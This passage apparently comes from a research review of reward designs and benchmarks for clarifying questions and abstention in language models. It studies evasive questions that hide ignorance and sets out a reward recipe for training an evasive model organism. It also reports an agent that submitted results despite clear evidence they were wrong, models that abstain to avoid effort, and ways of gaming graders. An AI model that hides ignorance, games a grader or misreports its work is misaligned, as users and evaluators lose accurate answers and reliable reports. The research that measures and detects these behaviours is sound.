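The bonus accounts for most of the asking. Without the information reward, the model still asked a clarifying question on about three quarters of the ambiguous requests, but its answers afterwards were worse. The scores after asking come from different sets of requests, so the comparison isn't exact. The evidence is stronger for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which learned to ask about equally often with and without the information reward. Without the reward, its answers after asking scored close to zero.

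Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In some cases the model answered its own question without waiting for the user. In others it restated the request as a statement, which gave the user nothing to reply to.

The last row shows why the copy has to be frozen. When the model in training calculated the gains for its own questions, the scores shifted as it changed, and it learned much less. Kong and colleagues' InfoPO also calculates its scores with the model in training, although it measures something different.

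The weakest result is that the model asked questions about 26.0% of the clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in the collection are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the requests that the model asked about were clear. Few of these questions can be hiding ignorance, because the model was given the relevant table and text.

The information reward may cause some of the questions about clear requests, since their rate is 16.7% without it. In raw scores, such a question gains more than it loses to the 0.3 penalty if the reply raises the frozen model's probability of the right answer by a factor of more than $e$, about 2.7. A simulated user who restates a clear request more explicitly might raise a weak model's probability by that much. This is conjecture, and after the same training, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked about only 3.1% of the clear requests, compared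 with 81.3% of the ambiguous ones.

To see whether the habit carries over, Li and colleagues gave the Qwen model two collections of general-knowledge questions without any documents, and it lacked many of the answers. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, where its answers scored 56.2 out of 100, and on 9.4% of those in NQ Open, where they scored 25.9. We would expect this difference if ignorance prompted some of the model's requests. But NQ Open consists of real Google searches, many of them ambiguous, so ambiguity could explain the difference just as well.

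The paper calls the model's questions sensible. In one, the model did ask which year the user meant by "this month", but in another it asked whether the user wanted to know which US gangster was due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939. The second looks like the trivia question reworded as a request for confirmation, to which a user can only say yes.

### Questions that users can answer

A relevant question can still be useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in software repair, where a user reports a fault and an AI agent has to fix the code. They removed details from real reports and had models ask for them. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the information and the shortened one didn't. Users usually know which version of Python they have, for example, but not the order in which the program's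 internal components run.

They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. Its reward has four equal parts:

- the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report;
- the share that differ from one another and from questions about other reports;
- the share that the user could answer;
- how much each type of information tends to help the agent, with error messages weighted highest.

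If a set of questions scores badly enough on an early part, it gets nothing for the later parts. This prevents the model from scoring well on answerability by asking for information the user has already given.

A separate coding agent then tried to repair 250 faults. It fixed 22.4% of them from the shortened reports and 41.6% from the full ones. It fixed 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's, a difference of only three faults. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked none.

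Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than never asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its instructions. Their other figures fit this less well. Removing the reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37.3% to 34.1%. An earlier version of the model had a higher share than the finished model, at 38.2%, but its success rate was just 24.2%, and it asked only 1.5 questions per report. Answerability probably matters, but it can't fully explain the differences in success.

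CLARITI's reward doesn't depend on the coding agent's knowledge or skill. If the agent lacks the skill to repair a fault, a request for the error message still scores well, even though the agent can't use the reply. CLARITI also can't warn the user that the agent lacks the skill, because it only writes questions.

A study from November 2026 shows that an untrained model's questions may have little to do with clarification. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) used dialogues from a simulated shop, where a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room with several jackets. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it was a shopping assistant and let it reply freely. It identified the right item 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% when they told it to answer immediately, so asking questions did not improve its accuracy.

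The untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and in only 26.1% of those that did. Most of its questions were offers, such as whether the customer would like to add the jeans to their cart, and only a handful were about which item the customer meant. The researchers had not told the model that it needed to identify an item. The result therefore shows a habit of ending replies with a question, and is weak evidence about whether models ask when they are ignorant.

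Useful questions improved accuracy in the same shop. Telling the model to ask once and then answer raised accuracy to 89.2%. Training it to imitate a program that always picks the most informative question raised accuracy to 99.0%, with an average of 0.43 questions per case. In BACE, the researchers' own method, this trained model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small separate network learns which to send. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. BACE reached 99.2% accuracy, also with an average of 0.43 questions per case.

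The task is easier than it sounds because the model sees a list of the items the customer could mean. If the list has only one item, the model doesn't need to ask. The details that distinguish the items are nearly always available, and the scripted customer always answers correctly, so a model in this shop rarely has reason to say "I don't know".

### Rewarding an honest "I don't know"

Zhai and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using a reward for abstaining. About 30% of the problems had no solution as written. One example gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. The model should reply "I don't know" and then explain that the value of $y$ is missing.

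| Reply | Problem with a solution | Problem without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" and a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" and a wrong account, or none | −1 | 0.3 |

The model also gets a point for the correct format. A clarifying question alone scores nothing, because the reply must contain "I don't know". The account that follows can be a question, so the model may still ask for the value of $y$ once it has admitted that it can't answer. This requirement rules out evasive questions, meaning those that replace the admission.

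Zhai and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and other fields.

| Model | Abstains when there is no answer | Abstains and says correctly what is missing | Says "I don't know" when there is an answer | Right when there is an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
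| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1 recognised more of the unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Giving the untrained model five examples in its prompt produced much of the same behaviour, so it already had some ability to abstain and explain why. Training on unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy on answerable ones. The version trained without unanswerable problems got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1.

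Abstain-R1 learned to report only gaps in the question. If a problem has a solution that the model can't find, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer scores 0, so the reward penalises the model for admitting its ignorance. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and assigns probability $u$ to the problem having no solution. If it can name a plausible missing detail, the expected reward for "I don't know" is $u - (1-u) = 2u - 1$, which is better than the score for a wrong answer when $u$ is above one half. Training therefore gives the model a reason to say "I don't know" when it thinks the problem probably has no solution, but not when it only doubts its own ability to find one.

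The same bias affects how the tests count errors. Zhai and colleagues treat every "I don't know" in reply to an answerable question as false. Some of those replies may have been accurate, because the untrained model got less than half of these questions right.

Ren and colleagues' training gives a reward of zero when the model admits a limit on a problem it has failed to solve, and is better suited to questions like the birthday one. Zhai and colleagues have a better check on what the model says after it abstains. No published reward seems to combine both methods with a test of whether the user's reply helped.

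### Choosing between asking and abstaining

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) trains a model to make a choice that CIGAsk leaves out. The model should answer if it has all the information it needs, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and abstain if the user couldn't. In one example, a user who has worked for fourteen months asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right law, which requires two years' service, but says yes without asking how long the user has worked.

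PassiveQA turns a collection of documents into a network of facts and trains Mistral-7B to choose an action based on the request and the nearby facts. If a pension plan depends on employment type and years of service, and the user has mentioned neither, the model should ask about them. If nothing in the network concerns the request, it should abstain. The training examples came from existing datasets that already suggested the right action, so the model learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

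The trained model abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have. The best system without this training did so in 13.3% on a smaller sample, although a simpler system that did worse overall had reached 26%. Improving the search system raised its rate of unsupported answers from 42.7% to 51.7%, because it found more text that looked relevant.

Asking was much harder to learn than answering or abstaining. The model scored 71.2 out of 100 for answering, 63.4 for abstaining and 32.6 for asking, on a scale that combines how many cases it found with how often its choice was right. Accuracy was 78.4% on single requests but 25.6% on requests within a longer conversation. Baidya attributes much of this to a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off earlier messages. In one case the model abstained when asked whether "she" had won awards for "that performance", because the text identifying "she" had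 been cut off.

In another error, someone asked PassiveQA for Iceland's GDP. Its network contained facts about the country's location and nickname but none about its economy. The model chose to answer, and the system made up a figure. PassiveQA treated having facts about Iceland as a sign that it had the GDP, much as a model might guess Adam Kalai's date of birth after reading a lot about his research but nothing about when he was born.

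### Training an evasive model on purpose

Researchers often test their methods on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Since they know the fault is there, they can see whether a test finds it. A model trained to hide its ignorance behind clarifying questions would be useful for checking the proposed tests for such questions.

The simplest recipe rewards every clarifying question whatever the user says next, and penalises "I don't know". This would probably produce a model that questions everyone about everything. For questions to depend on ignorance, a right answer has to pay more than a question, and a question more than a guess that is likely to be wrong. One possible set of rewards for clear requests is:

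| Reply | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 |
| Clarifying question, scored before the user replies | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 |

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a clarifying question 0, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance −1. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, its expected score from answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so it should ask whenever $p$ is below one half. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for abstaining under the usual scheme, in which "I don't know" scores 0. If four dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are equally likely, a guess has an expected score of −0.5, while admitting ignorance scores −1 and asking "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" scores 0.

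The training should also include ambiguous requests that the model can answer after a clarification, so that it still asks useful questions. Training should probably begin with example conversations, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already sometimes produces. When Zhai and colleagues skipped the example conversations, their model correctly described the missing information only 8.5% of the time.

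*How to train your model organism* (2026) requires such a model to show the fault reliably, keep its general abilities, and write naturally. For an evasive model, writing naturally means asking varied and plausible questions. If it always wrote "Could you clarify?", a search for that phrase would catch it, and researchers would learn nothing about subtler tests.

An evasive model must also remain able to admit its ignorance. Penalising admissions could destroy that ability, leaving the model's questions empty but no longer evasive. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows that training can shift such admissions. Small models that had learned to see themselves as incapable favoured "I don't know" more than versions that had learned to see themselves as capable. After training an evasive model, researchers would therefore need to offer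 it "I don't know" as an acceptable reply and check that it chooses this mainly for questions it can't answer.

They would also need two models for comparison, one trained on the same requests to admit ignorance and the other trained to see a second meaning in clear requests, whether or not it knew the answers. A good test should distinguish the evasive model from both, especially the one that mistakes clear requests for ambiguous ones. Success would show that the test can detect evasion, but not that ordinary training produces it.

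Nobody appears to have published a model like this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained five faulty models with matching controls. The closest is a lazy model that completes 25% to 60% of a list of tasks and then stops. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models with hidden goals. One deflects requests that would increase animal suffering and conceals why, but it hides an agenda rather than a gap in its knowledge.

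The nearest published reward is in ACA-RL, from *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models partly on problems with a missing premise. A classifier sorts each reply into a category, and the category alone determines the reward: 1.0 for asking a clarifying question, 0.6 for giving a formula that leaves the unknown quantity as a variable, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for answering with a stated assumption, and −1.0 for answering with made-up information without saying so. No user ever replies, and "Could you give me more details?" earns the full 1.0 if the classifier counts it as an attempt to get the missing premise.

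These problems really are missing a premise that a user could supply, so this doesn't make ACA-RL a way to train evasion. The other 70% or so of the training problems were complete, and the model had to answer those correctly. The trained models kept most of their ability on ordinary problems. Tong and colleagues also found that models learned to abstain early in training and to ask more slowly, even though asking earned more than three times the reward. To use the method to study evasion, researchers could apply the same rewards to clear questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

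### Labels, simulated users and small models

CIGAsk needs someone to label every training request as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues suggest that disagreement among a model's sampled answers could replace these labels. This would be a mistake for knowledge gaps. A model gives many different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so the request would count as ambiguous, and the model would gain 0.3 for asking an empty question instead of losing 0.3 as it does now. A safer substitute would use only the part of the disagreement that disappears when someone clarifies the request.

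The simulated users are another weakness. The customer in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop never makes a mistake, and CLARITI's user takes answers from the full report. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the 3-billion-parameter simulator that often misstated what the user meant, the share of ambiguous requests the trained model asked about fell from 87.3% to 46.2%, and its score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.536. A model may stop asking good questions if users often answer them badly.

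These researchers trained only small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues report a single training run for each setting. Larger models know more, so they have fewer gaps to hide, but they may also be better at writing questions that satisfy a judge. These experiments don't show which effect matters more.

The most serious objection is that a model may learn to abstain to avoid effort. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model solves one type of problem one time in five. Trying to answer then earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, so training favours abstaining. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all score the same, and the model gets no signal that a longer attempt would have succeeded. *KARL* (2026) calls this abstention collapse, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026)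 offers a mathematical theory of it.

Abstain-R1 shows a milder form of this problem. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, it said "I don't know" to 36.2% of them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which models notice that information is missing but continue reasoning. Its reward also subtracts a point for abstaining on a well-defined problem, so, like Abstain-R1's, it penalizes a model for honestly admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

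*TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with how often the model's attempts succeed. This is fairer to a model that has no chance of knowing the birthday. But a model that stops reasoning early will fail more often, which raises its reward for abstaining. Researchers could avoid this by measuring success with a frozen copy of the model given plenty of time to reason, much as Li and colleagues froze the copy that scores questions. An "I don't know" would then earn credit only if that copy couldn't find the answer either.

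## What benchmarks of questioning and abstention measure, and what they miss

Tests of questioning check whether a model asks for information the user has, and tests of abstention check whether it declines to answer when it should. An evasive question is both a question and a way of declining, so whether it counts against a model depends on the kind of test, and sometimes on one line of the grading instructions.

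### Questions that get the missing detail

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five details that an AI agent needs in each of 300 programming tasks. For example, one task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent usually discovers that a detail is missing only after it has started work.

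The agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a human colleague. A language model compares each question with a list of the task's obstacles. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing detail, and if not, it returns "irrelevant question". The score combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that target an obstacle, with recall $R$, the share of obstacles that its questions resolve:

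$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, and three of them resolve the task's three obstacles. Its recall is 1 but its precision is $3/50 = 0.06$, so it scores $2 \times 0.06 / 1.06 \approx 0.11$. An agent that asks three questions and resolves two obstacles scores 0.67. The table gives some of the results as percentages. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

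| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 50 | 42 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 48 | 43 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62 | 29 | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 | 28 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 18 | 28 | 4 |

When given every missing detail at the start, the models in the main comparison passed 75% to 89% of the tasks. Most of their failures without those details therefore come from not asking, or from asking about the wrong thing. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged no more than 1.5 questions per task, although a task has nearly four obstacles. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that models' questioning can improve quickly from one release to the next.

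We can learn little about hidden ignorance from these results, because Trinh and colleagues deliberately excluded it. They chose tasks that strong models can do with full information, and hid only details that an agent can't find or guess. The formula also works only for tasks with at least one obstacle, because otherwise recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This rules out clear requests, where an evasive question is easiest to recognise.

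The formula is also less resistant to spam than it looks because, as written, it counts every question that targets an obstacle as relevant, including repeats. An agent that asked three good questions and then reworded them 47 times would still have a precision of 1.

In some of the failures, the agent did conceal a problem, but it did so by submitting work rather than by asking a question. With the tool available, Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 failures on database tasks in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of these, it submitted its result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong.

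### Whether the reply helps

*Clarify-Then-Search* scores clarifying questions by the results of the search that follows them. It uses 518 requests based on searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu, each in a full version and a vague one. The tested model receives the vague version and asks one to three questions. A simulated user answers them using only the full version. Another model rewrites the request using those answers, and a search agent runs it. The score, out of 100, is the weighted share of important facts recovered, compared with a search on the full version.

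When models asked no questions, the average score was 19.4. Asking one question raised it to between 22.5 and 26.5, even though most of these questions were answered "unknown". For four of the seven models, the median score was about the same with one question as with none, so most of the gain came from a minority of requests.

Many of the failed questions were about location. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked 236 questions that were only about a region, and the user couldn't answer 87% of them. But location questions don't account for all the failures. Kimi K2 asked about regions least often, in 14% of its questions, and still got "unknown" as an answer 67% of the time.

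When GPT-5.2 went from one question to three, the share of conversations with no usable reply fell from 62% to 19%, but its score stayed at about 26, so getting a usable reply wasn't enough to raise the score either. The test also can't detect needless questions, because every model has to ask.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to ask. They delete details from long office, coding and tool-using tasks, then run agents on the edited tasks to find out which details matter. A missing detail is critical if the agents always fail without it and harmless if they always succeed, in which case asking about it is unnecessary. This test is more reliable than having someone label a request as ambiguous, but its results depend on which agents the researchers use.

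They also had a language model flag faults in the questions. It flagged excessive asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt as Sonnet, yet being able to ask raised each model's pass rate by 32 percentage points.

An agent's question rate also depends on what it is told about the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and 124 when they described the user as very busy. Anyone comparing question rates between models has to keep such instructions the same.

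### Knowing what to ask, and how much a question yields

In most tests, a model can guess well enough to hide poor questioning. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, mentions a model with 30 billion parameters that answered 60% to 70% of cases in a medical test correctly from the incomplete description alone. The paper's own test, MT-InfoSeek, prevents this by using problems where the missing values are known exactly. In one, the model has to find $F_3 = 3C - F_1 - F_2$ and is told only that $F_2 = 25$, so it should ask for $C$ and $F_1$. Several versions of each problem start with the same information but have different answers, so a model that always makes the same guess can't be right every time.

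Models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing and often couldn't pick out the values they needed, even when told how many there were. They also tended to answer before they had enough information. In the part of the test based on the game Twenty Questions, different models drew different conclusions from the same questions and replies, so a test has to record the questions and the final answer separately.

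*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) measures information gain directly. A model sees $N$ Wikipedia paragraphs and has to identify a secret one with exactly $\log_2 N$ yes-or-no questions, which is ten questions for 1,024 paragraphs. A second copy of the model sees only the secret paragraph and answers. If a share $p$ of the answers are "yes", each question yields at most $H(p)$ bits, the entropy of that split. The model needs a full bit from every question, which requires $p = 0.5$. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol got "yes" to 49% of their opening questions, or almost exactly 1 bit per question, and won 82% and 72% of their games. Claude Opus 5 got "yes" to 22%, or 0.76 bits per question, and won 41%. Across six models, the correlation between bits and wins was 0.88.

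This calculation has the advantage of not needing an AI judge. But $H(p)$ measures only how unpredictable the replies are, not whether they depend on the right answer. If the second copy answered by flipping a coin, each question would appear to yield a full bit but would reveal nothing. Potash found a milder version of this problem. As answerer, Opus 5 often said "no" wrongly, so its low figure partly reflects bad answers rather than narrow questions. The measure also doesn't capture ignorance, because the players have all the facts in front of them.

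### What people do instead

People don't ask about every ambiguous phrase, so a good assistant needn't either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" what to make. Phrases such as "the red end" were sometimes ambiguous, but a builder's later question came near the ambiguous phrase in only one case. Builders did ask about missing details of the task, such as the colour of a block. They often built something first and then asked "like that?"

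Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters asked about five ambiguous references to objects, whereas the human builders had asked about none. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the instructions required the models to include a question if anything was potentially unclear. Madge and colleagues also didn't test whether the extra questions would have helped.

Acting first and checking afterwards has an advantage they don't discuss, which is that a model can't easily use it to hide ignorance. A model that says "It was Merry Clayton, if you mean the recording. Is that the one?" has committed to an answer before the user replies. If it doesn't know the singer, it has to guess or admit that it doesn't know.

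### How tests of abstention grade a question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Making models larger hardly helped, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not.

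Their definition of abstaining includes expressing uncertainty, saying "I don't know" and asking for clarification. Including clarification makes sense when the request is vague. But one of their six categories consists of questions that nobody could answer even with more details. A clarifying question cannot obtain anything useful in that category, yet it still counts as a success.

The questions in AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, come closer to the birthday question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions, filtered them to remove ambiguity, and told models that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones, $p$ partly correct ones and $a$ questions not attempted, they calculate

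$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}.$$

Under the grading instructions, a reply counts as "not attempted" if the model says it doesn't know or if it "needs more context or tools". So "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" should get the same grade as "I don't know", even when it is an evasion. A model that replied "Could you clarify?" to all 6,000 questions would score 0 and have a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested.

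We can't tell from the published figures whether models with good scores are evasive, because admissions of ignorance and clarifying questions are counted in the same category. In the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79% correct answers. Subtracting the score from the percentage correct gives about 12% incorrect answers, so Fable gives a wrong answer to more than half the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's replies are more useful to check, because its hallucination rate is only 4% and nearly all its failures are therefore partial answers or replies that don't attempt an answer. Splitting those replies into admissions and clarifying questions would take little work, and since the benchmark's questions are meant to be unambiguous, almost any clarifying question would be suspicious.

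*Know2Guess* (2026) separates useful abstention from unnecessary abstention. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions where an answer was expected. The test counts all of those abstentions as unnecessary, but some were honest if Qwen3-8B lacked some of the facts.

The table compares how the tests treat the two replies.

| Test | A reply that is only a question | "I don't know" |
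| --- | --- | --- |
| HiL-Bench | Helps if it targets a listed obstacle, otherwise hurts | The task fails |
| *Clarify-Then-Search* | Required | Not an option |
| LHAW | Helps if the task then succeeds | The task fails |
| MT-InfoSeek | Helps if it asks for a needed value | Not an option |
| Wikipedia game | Required | Not an option |
| AbstentionBench | Counts as abstaining | Counts as abstaining |
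| AA-Omniscience | No penalty | No penalty |

Only abstention benchmarks give credit for admitting ignorance, and they give the same credit for asking a question, so their scores don't distinguish the two. AskBench and ConfuseBench don't distinguish them either, because they have no category for "I don't know".

### A test with four kinds of request

To measure evasion, a test has to vary two things separately: whether the request is ambiguous and whether the model knows the answer. The four kinds of request in the proposed experiment on hidden states would also work for a test of behaviour alone, which outside researchers could run on closed models. It could go like this:

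1. Put a fully specified version of each request to the model ten times, with "I don't know" allowed. Treat the fact as known if at least eight answers are right and unknown if none are, and drop everything in between. An ambiguous request is known only if the model knows the answer to every meaning, and unknown only if it knows none of them.
2. Match the four groups for subject and for how famous the people or things in them are.
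3. Let the model reply freely, and record whether it answers, asks, admits ignorance, hedges or offers a generic reflection. A question that comes with an admission counts as an admission.
4. Reply to each question from a script. If the request is clear, the script confirms its only meaning. If it is ambiguous, the script gives a meaning that the model did not choose when told to answer at once. No script contains the answer.
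5. Let the model answer, and count how many wrong answers the reply corrected.

The fourth step makes the user's intended meaning differ from the model's default answer, so that a question isn't counted as useful when the default would have been right anyway. For example, if the model would have given the 2018 carryforward figure without asking, the user means 2019, and the model can answer correctly only by using the reply.

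Scripts make the test repeatable, but some of the conversations should involve real people, who can misunderstand a question or give up. It is worth measuring separately how often they leave with neither an answer nor an admission that the model doesn't know.

The figures below are invented for illustration. Each model gets 100 requests of each kind and responds to 25% of the total with a question.

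| Request | Genuine: questions | Genuine: admissions | Genuine: answers corrected | Evasive: questions | Evasive: admissions | Evasive: answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, known | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, unknown | 3 | 85 | 0 | 46 | 42 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, known | 80 | 0 | 76 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Ambiguous, unknown | 15 | 73 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 158 | 76 | 100 | 86 | 7 |

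The most useful comparison is between the two rows of clear requests, where ignorance raises the genuine model's question rate by 1 percentage point and the evasive model's by 44.

Existing scores would miss much of this. Suppose both models answer the other 98 clear, known requests correctly and give wrong answers to the 12 clear, unknown requests that they neither question nor decline. Under AA-Omniscience's rules, each model has 98 right, 12 wrong and 90 not attempted, so both score 43 with a hallucination rate of 12%.

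Ask-F1 does separate the two models. If we pool all 400 requests and treat each ambiguity as one obstacle, the genuine model scores 0.63 and the evasive one 0.35. But of the evasive model's 52 questions that are counted as correct, 44 are about requests it can't answer under any meaning. Its low score would look like ordinary poor judgement about what to ask.

The table alone doesn't prove evasion either, since a model that mistakes clear requests for ambiguous ones would also ask more questions when it lacks the answer. As in the experiment on hidden states, researchers would have to repeat the clear requests the model can't answer, make "I don't know" as acceptable as a question, and check whether the model now admits ignorance in the 46 cases where it had asked a question.

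Real differences will be much smaller than these. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the question rate from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 770 requests in each of the two clear groups.

### Where the test could mislead

The hardest step is deciding what a model knows. Ten wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks a fact, since a detail in the user's reply might help it recall the answer. In that case the question was useful, and the count of corrected answers would show it. Obscurity is harder to handle, because models mostly lack obscure facts, and a model that questions people about every unfamiliar name could look evasive. The known and unknown facts therefore have to be matched for obscurity. This should be feasible, because Aijaz and colleagues found that popularity alone was a weak guide to whether a model knew a fact.

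*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds to the evidence that models can register that a problem has no solution and still not say so. If a model never says "I don't know" under any instruction, behavioural tests can't show whether it was able to, and only studying its hidden states could.

Relying on AI judges is especially risky when the behaviour is rare. AbstentionBench's judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 replies are clarifying questions, and that a judge finds all of them but also mislabels 5% of the other replies. It would flag about 79 replies, most of which aren't clarifying questions. People would have to check every flagged reply.

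Changing the judge can also change the size of an effect. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, one question from GPT-5.2 raised the score by 7.0 points with the original judge, Baidu's ERNIE, but by only 2.1 with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. The systems ranked in the same order, but the lead of GPT-5.2's questions over ERNIE's shrank from 3.0 points to 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. Judges do better with narrow decisions. Potash used three judges to check whether a paragraph had a given property, and they agreed about 98% of the time.

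Developers may also train models on whatever a test rewards. Trinh and colleagues did this openly with a model of 32 billion parameters. They added 0.3 to its reward for a question that targeted an obstacle, subtracted 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and added up to 1 more for the share of obstacles it had asked about. The model got better at asking and passed more tasks. But the reward has no term for finishing the task, and asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a one in four chance of targeting an obstacle. Like AskBench's reward, it therefore doesn't depend on whether the model can use the reply.

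Keeping test questions private only partly prevents this. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones. But a model can learn the grading rule, which treats clarifying questions and admissions of ignorance alike, without seeing any test questions.

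The four-part test also has a loophole, because a model could learn to begin every question with "I may not know this, but", and all its evasive questions would then count as admissions of ignorance. Evaluators could detect this habit by counting admissions on requests the model can answer correctly. If the disclaimer is just as common on those requests, it isn't evidence of ignorance.
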